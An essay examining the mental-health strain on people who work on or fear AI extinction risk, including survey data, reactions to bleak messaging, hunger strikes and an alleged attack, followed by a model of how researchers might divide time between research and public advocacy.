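Checking the news about AI can keep people afraid of it. Greenberg has a friend who flies regularly and is still terrified of it. The friend studies the weather reports before each trip and cancels if they look doubtful, so he learns only that flying is safe for people who check constantly. Someone who reads every story about AI may have a similar problem. Greenberg guesses that at least 97% of the time they find no new danger and just remind themselves of an old one. Reading about AI all evening doesn't make it any safer, even if listeners are right to object, as Rodriguez expected them to, that flying is safe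 and AI may not be.

People trying to prevent extinction can feel guilty about resting because their work never reaches a clear end. One person told Greenberg's team that because the need is effectively unlimited, "'I did enough today' almost never arrives". Another alternated between frantic work and burnt-out procrastination. Rodriguez admitted that some of her guilt came from believing she was special and might be one of the few people who could make a difference. She now thinks she is playing a modest part, and that a few extra hours this week won't save the world.

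Other problems come from living among people who don't share the belief. A psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety has described several typical cases. In one, a researcher lives far from the field's main centres and has nobody nearby to talk to. He brings up alignment at his aunt's birthday party, where his relatives are mildly curious and then lose interest. In another, an anxious woman's therapist treats her fear of AGI as irrational, and she becomes more anxious because even her therapist doesn't understand her.

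Ordinary plans can also come to seem pointless. The psychotherapist describes an engineer at a company working on ageing who decides that AGI will either kill everyone or cure ageing by itself. He quits his job and starts to wonder whether he should bother to invest, exercise or floss. Some well-known people in the field have made similar choices about money. Soares told The Atlantic that he had stopped saving for retirement because he didn't expect the world to last that long. That may be a calm decision based on his beliefs rather than a symptom, but it will be expensive if he is wrong.

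Experience doesn't protect people from these psychological costs. Bengio told a New York Times columnist in 2024 that he had trouble sleeping when he thought about the future. Kurtz (2025) quotes the column in *Apocalypse Now?* and reports that Bengio particularly feared that an AI system would design a lethal pathogen.

### How common the problems are

Greenberg's team surveyed people who work on AI and other existential risks, on animal welfare, and on building the effective altruism movement. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, most of them aged 25 to 45 and with less than ten years in their field. When given a list of psychological problems connected with their work, 68% reported difficulty switching off, 60% imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough for the job), 59% some experience of burnout, 56% guilt, and 54% anxiety or worry. Fewer reported loneliness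 (32%), hopelessness or depression (29%), relationship difficulties (28%), and fear of death (22%).

The median respondent chose six problems. About half (52%) said these problems harmed their productivity at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Most were under strain but still functioning, and very few seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression.

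These percentages are only a rough guide. With so few respondents, chance could shift most of them by about ten points either way. People who are struggling may be more willing to fill in a survey about it, while those who have already quit would be missing. "Some experience of burnout" can mean anything from a bad month to a collapse. The survey also groups people worried about factory farms with people worried about superintelligence, so the results don't describe AI safety workers alone, still less people who campaign about AI.

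For a 2024 survey on AI safety careers in Australia and New Zealand, an organiser interviewed 35 people about what was holding them back, then used their answers to write a questionnaire. Of the 37 people who completed it, 17 already worked in the field and 20 hoped to. Of the 36 who answered a question about loneliness, 26 had felt lonely or disconnected at least sometimes while pursuing an AI safety career, and 14 of those felt it often or always. About 83% had at least sometimes felt negative emotions such as low confidence, self-doubt or fear of failure.

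These respondents rated the lack of well-paid local jobs as their biggest obstacle, followed by the lack of mentors. The questionnaire covered fear of failure but not fear of extinction, so it can't show how much fear of extinction contributed to their difficulties. It does show that people can have a hard time in this field for reasons that apply equally to other careers, such as acting.

### Fear of extinction or insecure work

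One reader of Greenberg's results asked whether fear of extinction was causing the strain. The reader had a GPT model find comparable figures for early-career academics, who also tend to be ambitious, work long hours and compete for status.

| Problem | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off | 68% found it difficult | 78% of PhD students put work–life balance among their top five concerns |
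| Feeling like an imposter | 60% | 42% of a group of Australian PhD students often felt this way |
| Low mood | 29% felt hopeless or depressed | 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms of depression |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% of a group of Berlin doctoral researchers were severely lonely during the pandemic |
| Leaving | 45% had considered leaving or cutting back | 51% of postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving because of their mental health |

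The questions were too different for a close comparison, even though the columns look similar. For example, a person can feel hopeless without having clinically significant symptoms, so the academics may well be worse off on that row. The table does show that a field can produce high rates of strain even if nobody in it expects the world to end.

The reader suggested that people in AI safety might prefer to attribute their exhaustion to feeling responsible for humanity's future, rather than to a stressful job with poor boundaries, because the first explanation is more flattering.

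Someone else drew the opposite conclusion from the comparison, replying that academia has bad pay, too many PhDs and little job security, whereas AI safety has plenty of money. If people in AI safety are just as unhappy without those problems, the subject itself must be adding to their unhappiness. This argument depends on AI safety jobs being secure, and many aren't. Fellowships often last only a few months, after which the fellow has to apply for an extension, a grant or a job. In one group of 18 former fellows, about 17% were unemployed five months after their extensions ended. Postdoctoral researchers, by contrast, tend to have contracts of a year or more.

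The psychotherapist says he sees these problems far more often in clients who work on AI safety than in others. This is some evidence that the subject of their work contributes to the problems. But he offers his services to people who feel that AGI has made life meaningless, so he would see more such people even if they were rare.

The order of the problems in Greenberg's survey suggests that ordinary job stress explains more of the distress than fear of extinction does. Trouble switching off, imposter syndrome and burnout, which are common in many demanding jobs, ranked highest. Fear of death and hopelessness, which are more obviously connected with extinction, ranked last and third from last. However, the two causes could easily make each other worse. Someone rejected by a safety organisation misses out on a salary, as they would if a bank rejected them, but may also feel shut out of the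 effort to save their own children.

Greenberg could use the answers he already has to test whether fear of extinction is the main cause of the problems his respondents report. People who work on animal welfare confront terrible suffering in their work and scarce jobs, but not the prospect of their own extinction. If they report the same problems at the same rates as people who work on AI safety, fear of extinction probably isn't the main cause. A larger survey could compare safety researchers on permanent contracts with those on short fellowships, and people who expect AGI in three years with people who expect it in thirty.

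A forum writer used Claude Fable 5, an AI model, to estimate how much work the AI safety field loses to mental health problems. The estimate was 6–7%, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between about 3% and 13%. For a field of 1,100 people, 6–7% would be the work of about 70. But the writer only skimmed the model's reasoning, and nobody has measured the field's output, so the estimate is a guess. Even an accurate figure would count only the work lost. As another reader pointed out, the belief that the stakes are enormous makes people anxious but also makes them work hard, so some of that work would be lost if they stopped believing it.

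### Whether taking action helps

The standard advice among PauseAI's volunteers for anxiety about AI is to do something about it. The founder of the group's Phoenix branch gives this advice to every new volunteer, based on personal experience. For about a year from March 2023, the founder donated, helped online and grew steadily more anxious, before breaking down in tears in the shower one evening. The founder then started the branch alone and, despite severe social anxiety, began by handing out leaflets. Nearly everyone was nice about it. Later meetings with legislators also went well, and one Arizona representative drafted a transparency bill after a single conversation.

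The same volunteer now reports feeling "anxious when I take action and depressed when I don't". The remaining anxiety is about presentations and talking to people rather than the end of the world, which sounds like an improvement. But this volunteer stayed, and someone who found leafleting unbearable and quit wouldn't be giving advice to newcomers.

Several of Greenberg's respondents similarly said their anxiety fell once they began to work on the problem, and a couple complained that the survey had no option for saying the work had improved their mental health. Greenberg compares this with behavioural activation, an established treatment for depression in which people schedule activities they used to value, even if they expect to get nothing out of them. They usually enjoy the activities more than they predicted, which makes the next one easier.

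Research on climate change partly supports the volunteers' advice. In a survey of 284 American students published in 2022, those who were more distressed about the climate had more symptoms of depression, but this link was weaker among students who took part in collective action such as campaigns and protests. It was no weaker among students who made individual efforts, such as saving energy at home. Collective action may help mainly because it provides company. But the survey was taken at a single moment, so it can't show which came first, and students who were already less depressed could have had more energy for meetings.

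Climate scientists are a less comfortable comparison, because some researchers describe them as suffering from pre-traumatic stress, a term others had used for soldiers about to go to war. The scientists' distress grows as the evidence accumulates, and few people around them can discuss it without dismissing it or making it worse. These scientists are already doing something about the problem, so action evidently doesn't protect everyone from distress.

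Nobody seems to have run the equivalent study on people who campaign about AI. Advocacy probably relieves some distress by giving people a task and a group of friends, which a researcher working alone on a grant may lack. It probably also adds distress, because campaigners have to describe everyone's death to strangers several times a week and accept that some will laugh. Someone who is lonely and feels powerless has more to gain from joining a campaign than someone who has good colleagues, dislikes conflict and already thinks about extinction all day.

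### The reaction to "Death with Dignity"

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post announcing, partly as a joke, that MIRI had adopted a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". He thought humanity was very unlikely to survive AGI and told readers to aim for dignity instead of survival. People could earn dignity by improving the odds of survival even slightly. His readers already accepted that AI was dangerous, so their reactions show how a very bleak message can affect people who believe it.

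At least two readers said the post got them started on alignment. One had assumed that experts had the problem in hand, learned from the post that they didn't, and resolved to try alignment research. Another reader expected the post to demotivate many people and harm some of them psychologically. Both effects could easily be real, since comment sections attract people whom a post has energised, and readers who despaired probably didn't comment.

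The post prompted so much discussion that two community members compiled *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022), a guide to the replies and other advice. Jeffrey Ladish objected to the image more than the strategy. "Dying with dignity" made him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He preferred "playing to your outs", a phrase from card games for a losing player who looks for the few cards that could still win. A writer called TurnTrout argued that people don't have to feel as bad as the odds look, because no rule of rational choice requires someone in a bad situation to be miserable.

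Others questioned the sense of emergency. Anna Salamon pointed out that people in an emergency skip sleep, meals and time with friends, which leaves them worse off later. That makes sense if the emergency is short, but for most people AI risk is a problem of years, and they will do more about it if they don't exhaust themselves now. A writer called Valentine went further and claimed that most discussion of AI doom on the forum was an addictive way to avoid emotional pain. Valentine wrote that someone panicking about a danger that rushing around won't reduce is "living in a mental hallucination". This may help a reader who can't sleep, but it is only speculation about why other people hold their beliefs, and it isn't evidence about whether those beliefs are true.

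Ladish's complaint is useful to campaigners because he didn't ask Yudkowsky to be more optimistic. A speaker can give the same low odds while comparing the situation to either a deathbed or a difficult game. Nobody has tested which comparison leads to more work, but a speaker can change it without being less honest.

### Frightened audiences

After Coxon's resignation in September 2026, the fear that AI could cause human extinction reached people who had never visited an AI forum. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) begins with Molly Kinder, who was walking home from her children's elementary school when she read on her phone that AI insiders thought this could happen, and stopped dead in the street. A year earlier, AFP's *Anxious parents face tough choices on AI* (2025) described a father of two boys who was "very worried" about deepfakes and about threats he wouldn't know how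 to detect. A few interviews can't show how parents in general have changed, but the later article describes fear of a far greater harm.

Parents can feel trapped by the news, because they can't undo the decision to have children. One parent, who learned how seriously some people took the risk only after a second child was born, wrote of feeling irrationally responsible for the children's future suffering and being unable to stop thinking about it. This parent had no relevant skills and could see no way to help. *Raising children on the eve of AI* takes a steadier view. Many groups in history have wrongly expected the world to end, and its author doesn't want to be a crackpot who leaves the children unprepared for a fairly normal life. The essay also mentions a friend's parents, who asked their priest in the 1980s whether it was all right to have a child, given the dangers of that time.

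Surveys give little idea of how many people the warnings have hurt. In Thriveworks' *Survey* (2026), one in four Americans said they felt anxious about AI. Thriveworks sells therapy, so it has an interest in finding anxious people. The question also covered AI in general, so the figure would include someone worried about losing an accounting job.

The political polls are more reassuring. People in constant dread of dying from AI would probably rank it among the country's main problems, but few of those who expect extinction do. The habit of agreeing with a warning and then carrying on as before frustrates campaigners but presumably protects most of their audience from distress. Serious distress is more likely among a minority, such as people who already have an anxiety disorder, and their reactions would be hard to infer from the average viewer's.

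According to The Decoder, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and François Chollet worry that predictions of doom will make people see a catastrophe as inevitable and become anxious and depressed instead of looking for solutions. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that pessimists "just get depressed and give up". In Greenberg's survey, 29% of respondents reported hopelessness or depression, so this does happen to some people, although the survey would have missed anyone who had given up completely. LeCun had also called the pessimists "apocalyptic cults", and he wouldn't have wanted the warnings to spread even if they caused no distress.

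A warning that leaves people with nothing to do seems especially likely to cause helplessness. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had failed to answer the most essential question, what anyone was supposed to do about the danger. People also disagreed about Hubinger's statement of support, which many saw, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), as either a terrible communications mistake or a calculated attempt at marketing through fear. Frightened readers therefore had little help deciding whether the danger was real, whether the speaker meant it, and what to do next.

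Frightening people can still be justified. Doctors tell patients about cancer, terrible as the news is, because patients can use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 million people see a warning about AGI and 1% of them lose a night's sleep over it, or 100,000 nights in total. If the warning also reduces the chance of extinction by one in a million, it saves 8,000 lives on average in a world of 8 billion people, and few would hesitate to accept the lost sleep. But if the warning changes nothing, people lose sleep for no benefit. A campaigner who can't explain how the fear will lower the risk therefore has a much weaker justification for causing it.

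The public's right to know doesn't justify exaggerating the odds or choosing the most upsetting picture because it spreads well. It also isn't a reason to raise the subject with a seven-year-old, who can't assess the claim or act on it. Campaigners who use parents' fears, as some do in messages about children, should expect parents to pass some of that fear on to their children.

### Hunger strikes and an attack

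A few people have risked their own health in response to the danger. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) describes how Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices on 1 September 2025. Trazzi, who makes videos about AI safety, started his own outside Google DeepMind in London that week. His main demand, described in *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, was for Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major companies agreed to do the same.

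On the third day of the fast, Denys Sheremet travelled from Amsterdam to join Trazzi. Trazzi told Dazed (2025) that he was hungry and got tired more easily, even on the stairs, but felt "energised by the support". He stopped after about a week because he had fainted and two doctors advised him to eat. Reichstadter and Sheremet were still fasting at that point, according to The San Francisco Standard (2025).

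A commenter under *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* could not reliably tell legitimate protest from "delusional self-harm" but leaned towards the latter. The commenter reasoned that a hunger strike can either force someone to give in or attract attention, but that Anthropic was never going to give in and only people who already agreed would notice. The commenter was too pessimistic about attention, since several news outlets covered the strikes. But neither company stopped, and it would be hard to connect the coverage with any policy change. Trazzi's remark about feeling energised shows how support can encourage someone to continue a protest that is hurting him. A campaign that praises such protests takes on some responsibility for the protesters' health.

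In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco, setting fire to an outside gate. Nobody was injured. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas, and local prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, among other crimes (Bloomberg, *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman*, 2026). The authorities allege that he travelled to San Francisco intending to kill Altman (Associated Press, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). According to court documents cited in Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026), he had written about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". The charges don't prove that he carried out the attack or establish his motive.

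The accused man had apparently followed PauseAI and posted in its online community. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that moderators had flagged one message as ambiguous and warned him, and that they banned him after the attack. PauseAI permits only nonviolent protest. It argues that if people with legitimate fears have no peaceful way to act on them, more individuals will act alone and without support.

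That is plausible, but this case doesn't support it well. If the allegations are true, the man had already found a peaceful group and that didn't stop him. The case is also weak evidence that warnings lead to violence, since tens of millions of Americans expect AI to cause extinction and almost none of them have attacked anyone. But a very small chance per person still matters when a message reaches 100 million people. Campaigners can reduce that chance by directing anger at laws and companies' decisions rather than at individuals and their homes, and by deciding in advance who will speak to a member whose messages become alarming, since a moderator's warning may not be enough.

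### What might help

The treatments with the best evidence are those that already work for anxiety and depression. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) teaches people to notice and change the thoughts and habits that keep them distressed, and many trials have shown that it helps. Rethink Wellbeing, a nonprofit that began with the effective altruism community, runs free CBT groups in which trained peers guide one another. These groups don't depend on scarce therapists, and lay people with suitable training can deliver some treatments well.

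Rethink Wellbeing's operations lead says that, judging by earlier groups, participants may gain four to eight productive hours a week. That is 10–20% of a forty-hour week, well above the 6–7% that Claude Fable 5 estimated the average worker loses in total. Both figures could be right if only badly affected people join the groups. But people often seek help when they feel at their worst and would have improved somewhat anyway, so without a comparison group the gain is probably an overestimate. Since Rethink Wellbeing can't yet reach everyone it would like to, it could give places to a random half of the next applicants, ask the rest to wait three months, and then compare the two halves.

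One standard CBT exercise may backfire for people worried about AI. Therapists often ask anxious patients to list the evidence for and against what they fear, which works well when the fear is that a friend has stopped liking them. Someone who has spent years studying AI risk has already done this and concluded that the danger is real. Greenberg prefers to ask how afraid a person would choose to be if they could set their fear with a dial. Most people wouldn't choose zero, but Rodriguez realised at once that she would turn hers down a lot. Patients can do this exercise without first agreeing with their therapist about AI.

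Several people have called for a list of therapists who understand AI safety, so that patients don't spend most of a session explaining alignment. Some therapists and coaches already offer this. One directory lists 80 providers, and an online group for coaches and therapists connected with effective altruism has 122 members. But one coach in the group has had about a dozen enquiries from the community in nearly five years, apart from those at conferences, and took on fewer than half of them. Listing more providers may not help much if people don't use the existing ones. Employers could do more by paying for sessions and telling new staff how to book them.

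Greenberg's remedy for compulsive news-checking is a service that sends him one story a day. He reasons that anything less important than the day's top story probably doesn't matter to him. A campaign spokesperson can't ignore the news that thoroughly, but could read two or three trusted sources at a fixed time and have a colleague call about anything urgent. This would cost nothing and fits what psychologists know about checking and anxiety. But the specific advice is based on Greenberg's own experience, and he gave it while promoting a self-help book.

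Someone who worries about AI but doesn't work on it can cut back further. One commenter who lives far from others in the field suggested setting a reminder to call a senator and a representative every month or two, deleting Twitter, and otherwise trying not to think about AI. This would probably reduce the risk about as much as reading the news every night, and possibly more.

Workplace norms are harder to change, and nobody has tested the proposals. People compete to work hardest if their colleagues admire it, and Greenberg thinks this can continue past the point where anyone benefits. A manager who takes holidays and doesn't send messages at midnight makes it easier for others to stop overworking. New staff could also tell their team before they start what tends to exhaust them and when they will be unavailable, which is much easier to work out before a crisis than during one.

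If insecure work causes much of the strain, funders may be able to help more than therapists can. A researcher with a two-year grant doesn't have to start looking for the next one after three months. The longer grant costs no more per month than a series of short ones, but the funder runs a greater risk of being stuck with a project that isn't working.

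## How much time a researcher should give to public advocacy

A researcher who wants to reduce the risk from AGI as much as possible should move time from research to advocacy, such as interviews, until another hour of advocacy would do no more good than the hour of research it replaces.

This rule compares single hours, so it doesn't depend on which activity matters more overall. A researcher who thinks alignment research is ten times as important as publicity may still be right to talk to a journalist on a Friday afternoon if the alternative is a fortieth hour of research that week, when they are tired.

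### Why the answer is rarely half and half

Research benefits from long periods of concentration. Each week, an alignment researcher has to read the latest papers, check on experiments and remember where an argument had got to before they can add anything new. Someone who halves their research time may therefore lose much more than half their output. The size of this loss wouldn't be clear from comparing scientists who talk to the public with those who don't, because journalists tend to call scientists who are already doing well.

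The first few hours a researcher spends on advocacy often do the most good. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and prompted questions at a White House press briefing, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). In 2023 the media wanted more interviews than MIRI could give, but demand fell in 2024, according to Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*. A tenth article making the same case would probably have done much less. But Coxon's warning reached a huge audience after years of similar ones, so coming first isn't essential. A researcher with something new to say can still be worth hearing.

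Public communication is also a skill that takes time to learn. MIRI's communications team had two people at the start of 2024 and hired three more by the end of April. Howe, one of the new writers, describes many false starts and a website that missed its launch dates. Senior staff knew how clever people in their circle misunderstood the argument, while the new writers had taught difficult ideas to more ordinary audiences, and each group doubted that the other's approach would work. Some of the team were disappointed by how little public writing they produced that year. Since these were full-time staff at an organisation that had been discussing the subject for two decades, a researcher who practises for an hour a week could take years to learn to do it well.

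### A worked example

Suppose three people each work 40 hours a week. Anyone who does research spends the first ten hours of it keeping up with the field, and every hour after that does a fixed amount of good. Advocacy has diminishing returns, so that four times as many hours do twice as much good. In invented units:

Total good = s × (research hours − 10) + k × √(advocacy hours)

Here *s* is the person's skill at research, and *k* combines their skill and reach as an advocate. The first term is zero for anyone who does less than ten hours of research. The table shows the total for different amounts of advocacy.

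| | s | k | 0 hours | 2 hours | 6¼ hours | 25 hours | 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong researcher with no audience | 10 | 5 | 300 | 287 | 250 | 75 | 32 |
| Well-known scientist | 6 | 30 | 180 | 210 | 218 | 180 | 190 |
| Gifted communicator | 2 | 20 | 60 | 84 | 98 | 110 | 126 |

The strong researcher should do almost no advocacy. The best amount for them is about four minutes a week, or three hours a year, enough to answer the occasional journalist honestly.

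The well-known scientist does best with 6¼ hours of advocacy. At that point, another hour of it would add about 6 units, the same as the hour of research she would give up.

The communicator would do better to give up research completely than to stop at 25 hours of advocacy, even though the last hour of each activity is worth 2 units at that point and the rule seems to be satisfied. Quitting research would free the ten hours a week they spend keeping up with a field to which they add very little. Anyone using the rule should therefore also compare the extremes, in case a compromise is worse than either.

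The answer depends heavily on *k*, which nobody can measure well. If the scientist's reach were twice as great, she would do the most good by leaving research altogether. A researcher who overestimates their appeal on television could therefore make a serious mistake by giving up too much research.

### Comparative advantage and colleagues

The scientist in the example is a better advocate than the communicator, but she should do much less advocacy. She is one and a half times as good at advocacy but three times as good at research, so an hour she spends on advocacy takes more away from research than an hour of the communicator's would. This is an example of comparative advantage, the economic principle that a job should go to whoever gives up the least by doing it, even if someone else would do it better.

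The value of the scientist's advocacy also depends on what her colleagues already do. Suppose an equally famous colleague gives 6¼ hours a week to the same audience, and their hours add up as if one person had done them all. Her first hour would then add about 5.8 units, slightly less than the 6 she would lose from research, so she should stick to research. If her colleague talks to American newspapers and she can talk to French legislators, her first hour is still worth 30 units.

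A researcher deciding whether to do more advocacy needs to know who else is speaking, and to whom, as well as what their own talents are. The answer may change when a colleague retires or loses interest.

### When everyone leaves it to someone else

Each researcher may reasonably prefer that a colleague give the interviews, but if they all rely on each other to do it, the public may hear from none of them.

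Suppose there are N researchers, and it is enough for one of them to speak. Speaking costs that person *c*, and each of them values having someone speak at *b*, which is larger. They can't consult each other, so each stays silent with the same probability, *q*. A researcher is indifferent between speaking and staying silent when the cost equals the value of speaking multiplied by the chance that nobody else will:

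c = b × q^(N−1)

The chance that all of them stay silent is then:

q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

If the burden of speaking is a tenth of its benefit to each researcher, two researchers both stay silent 1% of the time. The chance that everyone stays silent is 7.7% with ten researchers and 9.8% with a hundred. Adding researchers makes silence more likely because each becomes more confident that someone else will speak.

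The easiest way to divide advocacy work is for researchers to talk to each other. A group of ten could choose the two people who would lose least by giving interviews, and take over some of their other work. This would also keep all ten from spending a week preparing for the same journalist.

Researchers can also spend less time on advocacy, and take less personal risk, by making joint statements. In 2026 about 1,337 people signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that they included senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Signing takes minutes, and no company could easily punish so many of its staff at once. Some researchers still have to give interviews, because people will have questions that a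 joint statement doesn't cover.

### Credibility

Researchers can answer technical follow-up questions that most campaigners could not, and those at AI companies know things about unreleased systems that nobody outside the companies knows. People may also believe researchers because they are scientists. Many scientists worry that they will lose this credibility if they start telling the public what to do.

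In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues tested whether advocacy harms a scientist's credibility, in a study of more than 1,200 American adults. Each participant read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts, according to a co-author's article in The Conversation, *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* reports that five of the six advocacy statements did not harm his credibility or that of his colleagues. The exception was a call for more nuclear power. Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the study, welcomed it but warned in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) that it was not "a green light" for scientists to say anything they liked.

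A newer experiment found that advocacy could even slightly improve a scientist's perceived credibility. *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 996 Dutch adults who had read about replacing garden tiles with plants. Half read a neutral text featuring an invented professor. The others read a version in which the same professor told readers to remove their tiles and said he had removed his own. Readers then rated him from 1 to 7 on nine qualities, such as expertise, honesty and concern for society. The averages were between 5.1 and 5.3 in every group, but the advocate scored slightly higher, mostly because readers found him more sensitive.

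Two results were less encouraging. People who cared little about climate change rated the advocate lower than the neutral author, while people who cared a lot rated him higher. The advocate also didn't make readers feel more called upon to change their gardens, so a scientist may keep their credibility and still have no effect.

Garden tiles are also much less contentious than a worldwide halt to AI development. An AI researcher who asks for independent safety tests is in a similar position to the Dutch professor, since most people already agree. A researcher who wants prison sentences for building superintelligence is closer to Dr Wilson on nuclear power stations. None of these experiments involved AI, but someone could repeat them cheaply with a fictional alignment researcher and three or four real policy proposals.

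In earlier research reviewed by van Sebille and colleagues, readers who expected information and got persuasion trusted scientists less, unless the scientists were open about their motives. Climate scientists also lost credibility if they seemed to use a lot of energy. By analogy, audiences are likely to question a researcher who calls for a halt while helping to train the next model.

Showing emotion may do less harm than researchers fear. Howe worries in *Communications in Hard Mode* that it could damage MIRI's scientific respectability, because intellectuals tend to assume that people can't be impartial about things they have feelings about. But the Dutch professor gained credibility mainly by seeming to care.

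Taking sides in party politics seems to damage a researcher's credibility more than arguing for a policy does. In online experiments on 3,700 Americans and 135 journalists, participants rated invented academics most credible when they seemed politically neutral. The more strongly an academic's posts leaned left or right, the less credible people found both the academic and their research, and the less they wanted to read it. These effects were especially large among people with opposing politics.

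Hinton has ignored this danger. In June 2026 he said American science was in a "dire state" because of Trump (Callaway (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton*). In an October interview he warned of extinction and also called the president a "corrupt, senile felon" (Common Dreams (2026), *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*). Hinton is entitled to his opinion, and Trump's policies do affect science. But a law restricting superintelligence would need Republican votes, and remarks like these give Republican voters an easy reason to dismiss everything else he says.

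### Getting stuck in a public position

An advocate can also lose the ability to change their mind. Someone who has spent three years telling audiences that alignment is hopeless will be embarrassed to notice that it is going well, and may not realise that embarrassment is affecting their judgement. Bengio told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that people "don't even allow certain thoughts to arise" if those thoughts threaten who they think they are. He was talking about people who build AI, including himself before 2023, but the same could happen to people who warn about it.

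One reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy update feared that if alignment research appeared to make progress, MIRI would lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. This could happen even if the progress was an illusion, because most people couldn't tell the difference. Another reader replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people ought to trust it less if it turns out to be wrong.

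The second reader is right about honesty, but a researcher can reduce the risk by saying early on what evidence would change their mind, which makes changing it later less humiliating.

### Speaking from inside or resigning

Employees of AI companies who advocate publicly also risk losing their jobs, along with their access to unreleased models and to the people who make decisions about those models. Hinton told MIT Technology Review that he wanted to discuss safety without worrying about how it affected Google's business, and that "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that" (Fast Company Middle East). He also wanted to say some good things about Google, and thought people would find them more credible once he had left.

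News reports such as Fortune (2023) said Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely. But he later told Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that he had always planned to retire at 75 and had only timed his departure so that he could talk to the New York Times. At 77, he considered himself a bit old for research and saw warning people as his mission, so he gave up very little to become an advocate. A 30-year-old researcher with a mortgage and unfinished work would give up far more, and shouldn't treat his choice as a model.

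A resignation can convince people that a researcher is sincere, as Coxon's did for many people, but a researcher can do this only once per job. Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date, quickly in a field that changes every few months. Hubinger backed Coxon in public and stayed at Anthropic, so employees can sometimes say alarming things and keep their jobs, though his case is weaker evidence about other companies.

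Staying at an AI company makes sense for a researcher if their work makes the company's systems safer and the company lets them speak honestly. Resigning makes more sense if the company silences them, if their work adds to the danger, or if they were about to leave anyway. Either way, they should find out what their confidentiality agreement allows before they call a journalist.

### MIRI's change of direction

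MIRI has made the largest deliberate move from research to advocacy of any organisation in the field. It was founded in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, and turned to alignment around 2003, after Yudkowsky decided that greater intelligence wouldn't bring greater morality. In 2017 it began an ambitious new research programme, but by December 2020 Soares had concluded that this had "largely failed". MIRI started to scale back its alignment research around then, and moved towards communications and governance in 2023.

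MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the public and policymakers had responded to its warnings better than it expected. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI called policy work very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. It was in effect applying the rule, since it compared advocacy with the research it could actually do, which by its own account was going badly.

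Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, dissented in a footnote. She thought MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium to long term was research, and that technical arguments for government advisers, regulators and AI companies were scarcer than philosophical arguments for the public. She also expected more from influencing the companies than from regulation over the following one to three years. Almost three years later, no major government has adopted the halt that MIRI wants, so her caution about quick regulation looks sensible. But the company heads who backed slower progress in September 2026 did so amid intense public alarm, which is some evidence for MIRI's approach.

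A reader of the update thought MIRI had given up on research too early. The reader guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was insoluble. Scientific progress can also come suddenly, as it did when Einstein published special relativity. This is a good argument for funding researchers with new ideas, but a weaker one for keeping people on research they no longer believe in.

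MIRI can't yet tell how well the change has worked. At the end of 2025, it had about seven full-time communications staff, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and continued only a small amount of alignment research. It said it was too early to judge the book's impact confidently. It also wanted to hire someone to measure which kinds of communication are effective, which would have been useful two years earlier.

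In a comment under MIRI's fundraising appeal, a MIRI employee gave a personal opinion that the book was a "slam dunk" and that the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. A critic had asked how MIRI could tell which projects succeeded, and the reply didn't really answer the question. A book's sales are much easier to measure than its effect on safety.

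Donors seem satisfied. After the fundraiser fell short, MIRI received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Its reserves have roughly tripled. The shortfall now seems less important, although gifts from two rich donors are not evidence of broad public support.

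Researchers should be careful about copying MIRI. Its staff gave up research they had stopped believing in, and several already had an audience. Neither reason applies to a researcher whose experiments are going well and who has no audience.

### Bengio's return to research

Bengio has moved some of his effort from public warnings to research. In 2023 he felt "desperate" and had no idea how anyone could fix the problem, so he had little research to give up by warning people. He has since become much more hopeful about an approach he calls Scientist AI, a system that would predict what is true without having its own goals. He announced a nonprofit to work on this kind of AI safety research in *Introducing LawZero*.

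In April 2026 he told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that he was spending basically all his time on Scientist AI, except for policy questions. Later in the conversation he said he spent a large part of his time explaining the risks of powerful AI. People often misjudge how they spend their time, so a researcher who wants to apply the rule could start by logging their hours for a month.

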